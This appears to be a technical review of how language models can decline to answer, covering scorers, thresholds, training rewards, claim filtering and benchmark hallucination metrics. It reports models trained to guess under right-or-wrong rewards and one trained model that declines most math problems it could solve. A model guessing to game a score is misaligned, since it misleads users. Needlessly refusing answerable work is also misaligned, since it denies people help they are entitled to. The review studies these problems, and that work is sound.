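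Training the generator to decline worked less well. Terven and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries replies and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. At a requested level τ, a right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Averaged over the two settings, the variant with the lowest error rate answered 27.6% of questions and got 22.1% of those wrong. The selector answered 30.9% and got 14.5% of those wrong.

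One weakness of this training is that the model gets a signal about how serious errors are only when at least one of the sampled replies is "I don't know". The method compares each reply with others to the same question, and only the differences in reward affect training. If all the replies are answers, raising τ lowers every reward by the same amount, so the differences stay the same.

The comparison is not quite fair to reinforcement learning, because its runs used 504 training questions and the selector used 2,000. Results also varied a lot among the three repeats of each variant. It is therefore unclear whether a better reinforcement-learning recipe could match the selector. The selector also took far less time to train, with its three runs taking 1.9 hours in total, compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement-learning runs.

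### Declining partway through the reasoning

Current language models often write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) let the system stop partway through. At every token, a probe estimates the chance that the final answer will be right. If this estimate drops below a threshold, the system stops writing and declines to answer. In effect, an answer's score is the lowest estimate during its reasoning.

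This applies Chow's rule at every token, with the cut-off set to the value of declining relative to the value of a right answer. Davidov and colleagues prove that, if the probabilities are exact, the rule does at least as well as deciding before the first token. It can do worse than deciding at some later point, because reasoning that looks hopeless sometimes recovers.

They tested two small models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on GSM8K's school problems and OlympiadBench's competition problems. With the alternatives, the decision to decline came either before the model started writing or at one fixed early token. When 90% of the competition problems were declined, stopping partway raised accuracy on the rest from the best alternative's 34% to 64% for Phi-3, and from 75% to 91% for Qwen. Asking the model whether it could answer correctly was often about as good as declining at random.

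The distance from perfect ordering depends heavily on the target:

| Generator and problems | Base accuracy | Selective risk | Coverage | Coverage under perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, competition | 16% | 36% | 10% | 25% |
| Qwen, competition | 43% | 9% | 10% | 47% |
| Phi-3, school | 87% | 8% | 90% | 95% |
| Phi-3, school | 87% | 1% | 10% | 88% |

On school problems, at an error rate of 8%, the share of questions the system declines is within 5 percentage points of what perfect ordering would require. At an error rate of 1%, it has to decline 90% of questions, compared with 12% under perfect ordering. Even with a good probe, most of the extra declines at a strict error target remain.

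The main comparison does not include a scorer that reads the finished reasoning. The probe that runs at every token reads more text than its competitors, which may explain much of its advantage. A verifier that waits for the answer might rank just as well, but it would save no computing time. When the system declines 10% of questions, stopping partway saves 63% to 86% of the tokens that would be saved by declining before the first token.

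### When the questions change

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) took a model trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on a mixture of SQuAD and unfamiliar questions from other sets. With the model's own probabilities as scores, the system could answer 48% of questions at 80% accuracy. With scores from a calibrator, a small model trained to predict errors, it could answer 56% at the same accuracy. The calibrator's training data included some unfamiliar questions, from a different set than the unfamiliar questions in the test.

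Nearly all of this gain came from the familiar (SQuAD) questions. They made up 62% of the questions answered with the original scores and 68% with the calibrator. The familiar questions answered rose from about 30% to 38% of all questions, while the unfamiliar ones answered stayed at about 18%. The original scores were too high on unfamiliar questions, so the threshold had to be strict for all questions. The calibrator corrected this, which let the system accept more familiar questions. Answers to unfamiliar questions remained unreliable, with about four in ten wrong under either scorer, twice the average rate.

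Terven and colleagues' selector had a similar problem when they moved it from TriviaQA to NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, without retraining or recalibrating it. Its ranking remained fairly good, with a ROC AUC of 0.79 compared with 0.65 for the baseline, but its thresholds no longer matched its accuracy. Users who requested at least an 85% chance of being right got answers to 4.3% of questions, and 33.8% of those answers were wrong. At the 65% setting, 45.7% of answers were wrong. Under the study's scoring rule, a system that always declined would have done better.

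Part of this failure comes from the grading. When Terven and colleagues checked 75 NQ-Open replies by hand, they found 19 that exact matching had wrongly marked as errors. Correcting these raised the selector's average score to slightly below that of always declining. A developer could label some new questions and reset the threshold, but the new threshold would have to be very strict. A third of even the highest-scored answers were marked wrong, so there may be no threshold that meets a 15% target.

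The probe for stopping partway carried over better. When Davidov and colleagues trained it on school problems and tested it on competition problems, it ranked answers almost as well as a probe trained on the competition problems. It lost slightly more in the reverse direction but still beat all the alternatives. However, both sets are mathematics, so the change was smaller than from trivia to search queries. The comparison also measured accuracy at a given rate of declining, so it does not show that a threshold chosen for a 5% error rate on one set would give 5% on the other.

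Changes in the input can also worsen the ranking. Rabanser and Papernot took a classifier trained on clean photographs and added noise, blur and simulated weather to the test images. The excess area of the softmax score rose from 0.004 to 0.106 at the most severe level. Lower accuracy caused some of that increase, but the classifier also made many of its new mistakes with high confidence, so raising the confidence threshold removed fewer of them.

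## Experiments that change the generator or the form of the answer

A better scorer brings a system closer to the perfect-ordering limit, but moving the limit requires a better generator. Training and longer reasoning usually change both a model's answers and its scores, so a lower error rate may come from better answers, better ranking, or declining more often.

### School mathematics in 2022

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) tested a 70-billion-parameter language model, trained on written solutions, on the school math problems in GSM8K. The model produced 96 solutions to each problem, and a reward model trained on human judgments of individual steps scored them. The system used these scores to choose an answer, and declined to answer if the chosen solution's score was too low.

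| Declined | Selective risk | Declined under perfect ordering at the same risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.1% | 0% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 11.7% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 12.8% |

A perfect scorer could have removed every error by declining 14.1% of the problems. For every 100 problems, the first 30 the real system declined included about 12 of the 14 errors, along with 18 right answers. The next 20 included only one more error. The test had 1,319 problems, so the last row of the table is based on about ten wrong answers.

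Another version of the generator learned by reinforcement learning from final answers alone, without written solutions to imitate. It got 16.6% of problems wrong when it answered all of them. When the system declined 30% of problems, its error rate on the rest fell by a factor of about three, to roughly 5.5%, while the first system's fell by a factor of five. Both systems released about 79% of their right answers, but the second released 23% of its wrong answers and the first only 13%. So the second system was worse at ranking its answers, and its generator was also slightly less accurate.

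Uesato and colleagues suggest that the reward model can score an answer more reliably when the steps leading to it are sound. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 12.4% of those from the second generator contained a faulty step, compared with 3.5% for the first. But the two systems also used different reward models, so the generator may not explain the whole difference.

### Longer reasoning

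Current models can use more computation on a question by reasoning longer before they answer. Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, forced DeepSeek R1-32B and s1-32B to reason for between 500 and 8,000 tokens on 30 competition problems. The score was the probability the model assigned to its final answer.

Longer reasoning raised the accuracy of both models by similar amounts when they had to answer everything. With a threshold of 0.95, longer reasoning led to more answers, but the accuracy of those answers sometimes fell. The extra answers may have been to harder problems, so the drop does not mean the system got worse. R1's average confidence in its right answers also rose with longer reasoning, but this improves the ranking only if its confidence in wrong answers rises less.

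Jurayj and colleagues also scored the models at "Jeopardy odds", where a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and declining earns nothing. By Chow's rule, a system should answer at these odds when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses 20 points, the cut-off rises to about 95%. At Jeopardy odds and a threshold of 0.95, R1 did much better than s1 at long reasoning lengths, although the two were about equally accurate when they answered every question. R1's confidence scores may rank its answers better, or 0.95 may be a more suitable threshold for R1. With only 30 problems, the evidence for either explanation is weak.

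Longer reasoning helps much less with factual recall. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models without search access on three sets of factual questions. For most models, accuracy did not rise consistently with reasoning length. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned more than eight times as long on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of all questions it got wrong rose by 25 percentage points. Of the new errors, 95% were on questions it had declined when it reasoned for less time.

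Grok-3 mini did the opposite. Its share of wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by 4.4 points, but 93% of the errors it avoided became "I don't know" instead of right answers. For both models, longer reasoning mainly changed how often they answered, as moving a threshold does. Prompt wording can have an even larger effect. When Zhao and colleagues told GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to answer only if sure, both declined more than 80% of questions.

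Zhao and colleagues explain the lack of progress with information theory. If an answer cannot be worked out from the question, as with an obscure person's birthday, reasoning can only use what the model stored during training. Let *I* be the information the trained model contains about the right answer, and *m* the number of equally likely possible answers. However long the model reasons,

chance of not giving the right answer ≥ 1 − (*I* + ln 2) / ln *m*

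For a birthday with 365 possible dates and *I* = 0, the lower bound on the failure rate is 88%. The true rate is 99.7%, because the model can only guess, so the bound is loose but still shows that the model will usually fail. The bound counts declining as a failure, so it limits the generator's base accuracy. It doesn't determine how many failures are wrong answers and how many are "I don't know".

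Search removes this limit by bringing in new information. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find, GPT-5 mini with a search tool correctly answered 41.2% of questions when using short reasoning and 53.0% when using long reasoning. Wrong answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0% of all questions. Selective risk fell from 29% to 13%, while coverage rose from 58% to 61%. Declining cannot increase the number of right answers, so the generator must have improved. Without search, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by more than ten points.

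### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Developers can also train the generator itself to decline. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared two reward schemes for reinforcement learning. The binary scheme gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The ternary scheme gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, the same as Jeopardy odds. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents to consult:

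| Documents | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | none | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| Yes | binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| Yes | ternary reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |
| No | none | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% | 53% |
| No | binary reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% | 57% |
| No | ternary reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 30% |

With documents, ternary training raised the share of right answers by 7.8 points even though the model declined three times as often, so some of the improvement must come from better answers. Without documents, right answers fell slightly while wrong answers fell by 28 points. The shares of right, wrong and declined answers are not enough to tell whether the model became better at recognizing its mistakes or whether its original answers already came with usable signals that nobody had applied a threshold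 to.

Training with binary rewards produced the most right answers and almost eliminated declining. The training method, GRPO, compares groups of sampled replies. Under the binary scheme, "I don't know" never earns more than a wrong answer and always earns less than a right one, so the model learns to guess. *KARL* (2026) also finds that binary rewards have this effect, and that fixed ternary rewards can make a model decline too often. Many of the sampled groups contain only wrong answers and "I don't know", and in these groups declining always earns the highest reward under the ternary scheme.

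An older method, R-Tuning, trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it got wrong before the training. Wei and colleagues trained a model on CRAG with their version of this method, then tested it on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. It declined 91.3% of them and got 73% of the rest wrong, although the model had solved 83% of all the problems before the training. It had learned to decline without learning which mathematics problems it could solve. The model with ternary training declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

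### Changing the reward for declining

In theory, the reward for declining sets the threshold for answering. With +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and *r* for declining, Chow's threshold for the probability of being right is (1 + *r*)/2. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 therefore give thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. On CRAG with documents, Wei and colleagues got declining rates of 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% from these three rewards. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 wrong answers and 1.1 right ones per 100 questions. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 removed only 3.6 more wrong answers, along with 6.1 right ones. A stricter threshold on a single risk-coverage curve produces the same pattern, with more right answers lost for each wrong one removed.

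*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. But *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated ternary training on three models and three sets of factual questions, and the same three rewards changed coverage by less than five points in eight of nine cases. Sometimes a higher reward for declining led to more answers.

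The way GRPO compares replies may explain the weak effect. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a group contains only wrong answers and "I don't know", or only right answers and "I don't know", this division cancels the size of the difference in reward, so all three values of *r* give the same training signal. The value of *r* matters only in groups with all three kinds of reply. Such groups may have been more common in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

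*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a training scheme that gives the full reward for either a right answer or an expression of uncertainty, and nothing for a wrong answer. After this training, Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions about well-known and obscure subjects, and 27.5% of the science questions in GPQA. Always declining would earn the full reward on every question. According to the paper, the model still answers some questions because keeping its confident right answers earns the reward with the least change in behavior. If so, the rate of declining depends partly on how far training moves the model from its starting point, and a developer cannot predict it from the reward alone.

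### Better answers or better declining?

Zhang and colleagues designed a test that separates the two effects of such training. They measure how often the trained model answers, then set a threshold on the starting model's answers so that it answers equally often. Any remaining difference in errors has two sources:

errors after training = errors before − (mistakes corrected − new mistakes made) − wrong answers withheld

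For example, suppose the starting model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. The trained model declines 30 questions, 24 of which the starting model got wrong. On the other 70, the trained model corrects six old mistakes and makes two new ones, which leaves 12 errors, or 17%. A threshold on the starting model that withheld 30 answers, including the same 24 wrong ones, would leave 16 errors in 70, or 23%, so the trained model's lower error rate comes entirely from better answers rather than better choices about when to decline.

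The real results of ternary training (TruthRL) resembled this example. On average, the starting model had been wrong on 84% of the questions that the trained model declined. A threshold on the starting model's semantic entropy did just as well, at 85%, while a threshold on likelihood reached only 59%. So training seemed to improve the choice of which questions to decline only when compared with the weaker scorer. Training still improved the answers themselves, with about five fewer errors per 100 answers. One weakness of measuring declines this way is that a decline counts as justified if the starting model was wrong, even if the trained model could now have answered correctly.

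Zhang and colleagues then trained the same starting models for accuracy alone and put a threshold on their answers afterwards. They compared this with three methods that train models to decline. UCPO is a newer method that adjusts the reward for declining during training. Each row of the table compares systems at the same coverage:

| Method that trains declining | Average coverage | Selective risk | Starting model with semantic entropy | Starting model with probe | Accuracy-trained model with probe |
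|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 43% | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 56% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 41% | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

(All figures are averages over nine combinations of model and question set.)

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a threshold on the untrained model. TruthRL did better than that threshold, but training for accuracy and adding a probe did slightly better than TruthRL. This last advantage came only from Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points. A developer can adjust a threshold at any time, whereas a model trained to decline has a fixed rate of declining. Terven and colleagues' study of Qwen3-14B, described in the previous section, also favored a separate scorer.

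Accuracy training raised base accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every case. It sometimes made the ranking worse, especially for Llama 3.1 8B, where likelihood, semantic entropy and the model's own true-or-false judgment often became much less informative. A probe retrained on the new model could still largely separate right answers from wrong ones. At equal coverage, the accuracy-trained model had a lower selective risk than the starting model in 81 of 90 comparisons, by 3.6 points on average, so for these models the gain in accuracy usually outweighed the damage to the scores.

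### Removing doubtful claims

A long answer is often partly right. If a biography contains 20 claims and one is false, declining to answer discards 19 true claims. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) proposed removing only the doubtful claims. Its system splits a response into claims, scores each one, deletes those below a threshold and joins the rest into a new text. The best practical scorer generated five more responses to the same prompt and counted how many contained the claim.

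The researchers set the threshold using responses whose claims people had checked. For each response, they found the lowest threshold that would remove every false claim, as would any stricter threshold. For a target of 80%, the system uses a threshold strict enough for at least 80% of these responses. If new questions come from the same source, at least 80% of new responses will then contain no false claims.

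In tests with GPT-4 on 50 biographies, about a quarter of the original responses were free of false claims. Filtering out around half of the claims raised this share to about 80%. On search queries, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 points, and on mathematics problems, removing a tenth raised it by a similar amount. In one example, the system reduced a paragraph about Zamfir Ralli-Arbore to his years of birth and death and the statement that he was a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia.

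The filter returned informative text for most people, whereas a system that releases or withholds whole responses can answer at most 31% of questions when its base accuracy is 25% and its error target is 20%. This is consistent with the perfect-ordering limit, which applies to a fixed set of candidate answers. A shortened biography is a new candidate, and removing false claims raises the base accuracy by turning wrong responses into right ones. The limit still applies if we count claims instead of responses. When 70% of claims are true and at most 5% of the released claims may be false, no filter can release more than 73.7% of all claims.

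In mathematical reasoning, a step may also make sense only together with earlier ones. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore filters steps using a graph of which claims follow from which. It reports 90% factuality while retaining close to 80% of claims.

### How much content is left

The guarantee treats an empty response as free of false claims, so a filter that deletes everything meets any target. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that strict targets often led to empty or uninformative responses. They propose reporting how many responses still contain at least one claim, and how many contain enough correct information to answer the question. The second figure matters because a filter can keep several true claims and delete the one the user asked for.

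In October 2026, Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, tested filtering with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B. The models could search Wikipedia several times before writing a response. HotpotQA, one of the three question sets, requires combining facts from more than one source. At a 95% target, the results were:

| Generator | Questions | Non-empty responses | Claims kept | Non-empty responses with every claim supported |
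|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna | HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna | TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 21% | 12% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 39% | 27% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 60% | 39% | 95% |

After filtering, about 83 of every 100 GPT-6 Luna responses on Natural Questions are empty, 15 contain only supported claims, and two contain at least one unsupported claim. Empty responses count as fully supported, so about 98% of all responses do, but 11% of the non-empty ones contain an unsupported claim. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports the same problem with GPT-4o-mini.

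The scorer is a bigger obstacle here than the generator. Before filtering, 65% of GPT-6 Luna's responses to Natural Questions were already fully supported, so a perfect scorer could have released that 65% unchanged. The actual scorer multiplied the similarity between the search query and a passage by the similarity between the passage and the claim. This measures whether the claim and the passage share a topic, so a sentence with the wrong date can score as high as one with the right date. Chen and colleagues found that small models trained to test whether a text supports a claim matched or beat language models prompted for a confidence score, with less than a hundredth of the computation. Such a scorer might keep much more of GPT-6 Luna's text.

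The filter was even stricter because Rehman and Yeh calibrated its threshold on only 30 questions at a time. With so few questions, a 95% target sets the threshold at the highest score of any unsupported claim, so one unsupported claim with a high score can cause the filter to remove most of the text from every later response. Each model also judged whether its own claims were supported, so the table cannot show which of the two generators is more accurate.

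### Giving a less specific answer

A system can make a doubtful claim vaguer instead of deleting it. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) gives the example of Google's chatbot Bard, which wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The telescope has taken pictures of such planets, so removing "very first" would have made the statement true.

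Their method also begins by splitting a response into claims and scoring each one. For a claim below the threshold, the language model writes less and less specific versions, ending with no claim at all. It scores these too, and the system keeps the most specific version above the threshold. The model then combines the chosen versions into a new text.

To measure how much such a text still tells the reader, Goren and colleagues replace the usual coverage with the share of information retained. The information in a claim depends on how many things of the same kind it could describe:

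information = 1 − ln(number that fit the claim) / ln(number of that kind)

Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore carries 0.39 units of information and "born in England" carries 0.28. Replacing "born in London" with "born in England" keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the claim keeps none.

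Goren and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.2, on biographies and on questions about 38 subjects. Making claims vaguer instead of deleting them reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve by an average of 21% for biographies and 13% for the other questions. The area fell in all ten combinations of model and question set, with the largest reduction, 36%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies.

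Part of this gain comes from calculating risk as the share of remaining claims that are wrong. Suppose a response has seven true claims and three false ones. Deleting two of the false claims leaves one error in eight, or 12.5%. Making the same two vague enough to be true leaves one error in ten, or 10%. The reader sees one false claim in both cases, but the vague claims add to the total number of claims. A vague claim such as "born in England" may still be useful, depending on why the user asked.

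The method is also limited by how specific the true versions are. Suppose each of the ten claims carries 0.39 units of information, and two of the three false ones have a true version worth 0.28. With a perfect scorer, deleting claims keeps 70% of the original information and making them vaguer keeps 84%, both without errors. To keep more than 84%, the generator would have to produce a more specific true claim. Goren and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on both the language model and the confidence score. If a false claim gets a high score, the system leaves it unchanged.

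## What benchmark scores of current models show

Most of the experiments so far used small models, because researchers have to train them or read their internal activity. The public evidence on the largest models is mainly benchmark scores. Some factual benchmarks count right, wrong and declined answers separately, which is enough to calculate coverage and selective risk.

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

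*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post, used it to compare gpt-5-thinking-mini with an older model, o4-mini:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |

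o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers as the newer model. The newer model declines more often, 52 of every 100 questions, but 26 of the 48 answers it gives are still wrong.

Per 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini gives 49 fewer wrong answers than the older model and only two fewer right ones, so almost all of its extra abstentions appear to replace errors. The two rows look like two thresholds on one risk-coverage curve, but they come from different generators, and the scores don't show what gpt-5-thinking-mini would have answered on the 52 questions it declined.

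This also makes it harder to calculate how often a model must decline to meet a 5% error target. If the 52 refusals stand, the model has 22 right answers to release. With perfect ordering, it could release at most 22/0.95 = 23.2 answers per 100 questions, so it would have to decline at least 76.8%. If it could have answered all 52 correctly, its base accuracy would be 74% and the minimum would fall to 22.1%. o4-mini answers almost every question, so its minimum is in a narrow range, between 73.7% and 74.7%.

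### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess partly because most benchmarks reward guessing. Under right-or-wrong grading, a right answer earns 1 point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average. For example, guessing a stranger's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, while declining to answer earns none.

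Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score below an answer containing false statements. They conclude that adding a few special tests for false statements will not help much while developers compete on the main benchmarks.

Their proposal is to choose a confidence target *t*, state it in the question's instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and declining earns 0. The average score for answering is then

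*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when *p*, the probability of being correct, is greater than *t*, the stated confidence target, so the best policy is to answer only then. This is Chow's rule written as an exam instruction. The penalty for a wrong answer is *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 1 for a target of 50%, 9 for 90% and 19 for 95%. For 75% the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.

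A model that accurately estimates its chance of being correct and follows the instruction will have a selective risk below 1 − *t*, often well below.

With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini would score −51. With a penalty of 3, the scores would be −56 and −201. A program that always declined would score 0 and beat both models with either penalty. o4-mini scores higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini only if the penalty is below about 0.04, which corresponds to a confidence target of less than 4%. These scores are somewhat unfair to both models, since neither answered under such a penalty and either might have declined more often if told about it.

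This is why Kalai and colleagues want the target in the instructions. With a hidden penalty, models that decline more often win when the penalty is high and lose when it is low, and developers will argue about which penalty is right. With a stated target, a single model can do best at every setting by adjusting how often it answers. A tester could run the same questions at several targets to compare the error rates and plot a risk-coverage curve.

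The paper also explains why a generator produces wrong answers that need to be withheld. Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that such a model can also be used to classify statements, by labeling a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability and invalid otherwise. The model generates errors at a rate at least about twice this classifier's error rate, minus small corrections, so a model that often misclassifies statements will also generate false ones.

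For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the lower bound on errors depends on how often each fact appears in the training text. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% wrong. Correcting for the size of the training set lowers the guaranteed minimum to 7.7% with a million examples and 18.0% with 100 million. Poor calibration lowers it further, but pretraining normally keeps this deduction small.

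A finished system can still avoid errors. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program with a calculator and a fixed database of answers that replies "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no errors, but it declines nearly every question people might ask.

### Recent models

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, covers business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a confidence target of 50%. Only three leading models scored above zero when *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test.

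Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 on the current version, launched in October 2026, so it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 67.2% accuracy for the previous model, Fable 5.1, on the older version. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, contain similar counts. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of one of them, Claude Mythos Preview got 60.1% right on Anthropic's internal test 100Q-Hard and was unsure on 12.9%.

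| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Selective risk | Least declining for a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100Q-Hard | 60.1% | 27.0% | 12.9% | 31% | 36.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | AA-Omniscience | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 25% | 31.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 26% | 29.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 13% | 16.8% |

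(The last column assumes that the refusals stand. Selective risk leaves out partial answers.)

Fable 5.2 is wrong on about one answer in eight. The benchmark's update to version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores, so easier questions probably don't explain Fable 5.2's lead over Fable 5.1. The scores reflect a combination of models, because when safety filters flag a request, Anthropic's default settings pass it to another Claude model.

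To reach a 5% error rate while the system declines only the minimum 16.8% of questions, a scorer would have to block about two thirds of Fable 5.2's remaining wrong answers and none of its right ones. A real scorer would also block some right answers. If it blocked a fifth of the right answers and still met the target, the system would decline 33.5% of questions, about twice the minimum.

A net score can stay the same even when a model gives more wrong answers. Fable 5.1 answered more questions than Fable 5, and its right and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 percentage points, so the net score stayed at 43.4. With a penalty of 3 for each error, Fable 5 would have scored −0.6 and Fable 5.1 −4.2.

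Anthropic reports a similar tradeoff in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. On factual questions without search, the model declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was slightly lower, so slightly more than half of the additional answers were wrong. Answering improves the expected net score whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold suits a quiz but is far too low for a user who wants a 5% error rate.

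### What "hallucination rate" measures

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which many readers will take for the share of answers that are wrong. It is actually the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

This formula leaves out right answers. A model that answers every question and gets 90% right has a hallucination rate of 100%, because it never declines a question it can't answer, even though only 10% of its answers are wrong.

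The accuracy and hallucination rates that Jackson and colleagues report for three models in 2025 are enough to work out the other columns here:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers over all questions | Selective risk | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% | −6 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% | 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% | −10 |

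Claude 4.5 Haiku has by far the lowest hallucination rate of the three models but the highest selective risk, although its difference from GPT-5 in selective risk is within rounding. Haiku declines most of the questions it can't answer, but it can answer so few that its wrong answers still outnumber its right ones. An answer from Haiku is therefore more likely to be wrong than one from Grok 4.

The hallucination rate is closely related to *F*, the share of the generator's wrong answers that pass the threshold. The two are equal if the model never declines a question it would have got right and never gives a partial answer. Otherwise the hallucination rate is lower than *F*, because unnecessary refusals and partial answers enlarge its denominator. The rate therefore mainly measures how well a model withholds wrong answers, and calculating selective risk from it also requires the model's accuracy.

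Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates on version 1.1, both 4%. At that rate, a model's selective risk is below 5% only if it gets more than about 43% of questions right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. If a model with that rate got 5% of questions right, 60% of its answers would be wrong. OpenAI notes that it can be easier for small models to identify which questions to decline. A model with no ability in Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one with some ability has to assess each answer.

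*GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy also rose by four points, so the answers themselves must have improved. The effect on selective risk depends on the starting accuracy. If GPT-5.6 Sol got half the questions right, for instance, selective risk fell from about 48% to 30%, a smaller proportional drop than in the hallucination rate.

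Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 2%. Artificial Analysis's figure is 51%. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because "hallucination rate" refers to several rates with different denominators, and any such rate also depends on how difficult the questions are.

### Questions with no right answer

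Factual benchmarks such as SimpleQA contain only questions that have an answer, but real users also ask questions that rest on a false premise, leave out necessary details or concern something nobody knows. If one question in ten is like this, the generator's base accuracy can be at most 90%, and even a system that answers every other question correctly has to decline at least 5.3% of all questions to reach a 5% error rate.

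*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 data sets of questions that a model should decline to answer, including ones with outdated information or subjective interpretations. Larger models were hardly better at declining than smaller ones. Training models to reason at length made them 24% worse at declining on average, and they got worse even in mathematics and science, where this training is supposed to help most.

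The result fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning turned many of gpt-oss-20b's refusals into wrong answers. But the result is more than a year old, and several generations of models have followed those that Kirichenko and colleagues tested. The drop in GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate suggests that developers can now make reasoning models decline more often. However, AA-Omniscience tests gaps in knowledge, and a model may improve on it without learning to detect false premises.

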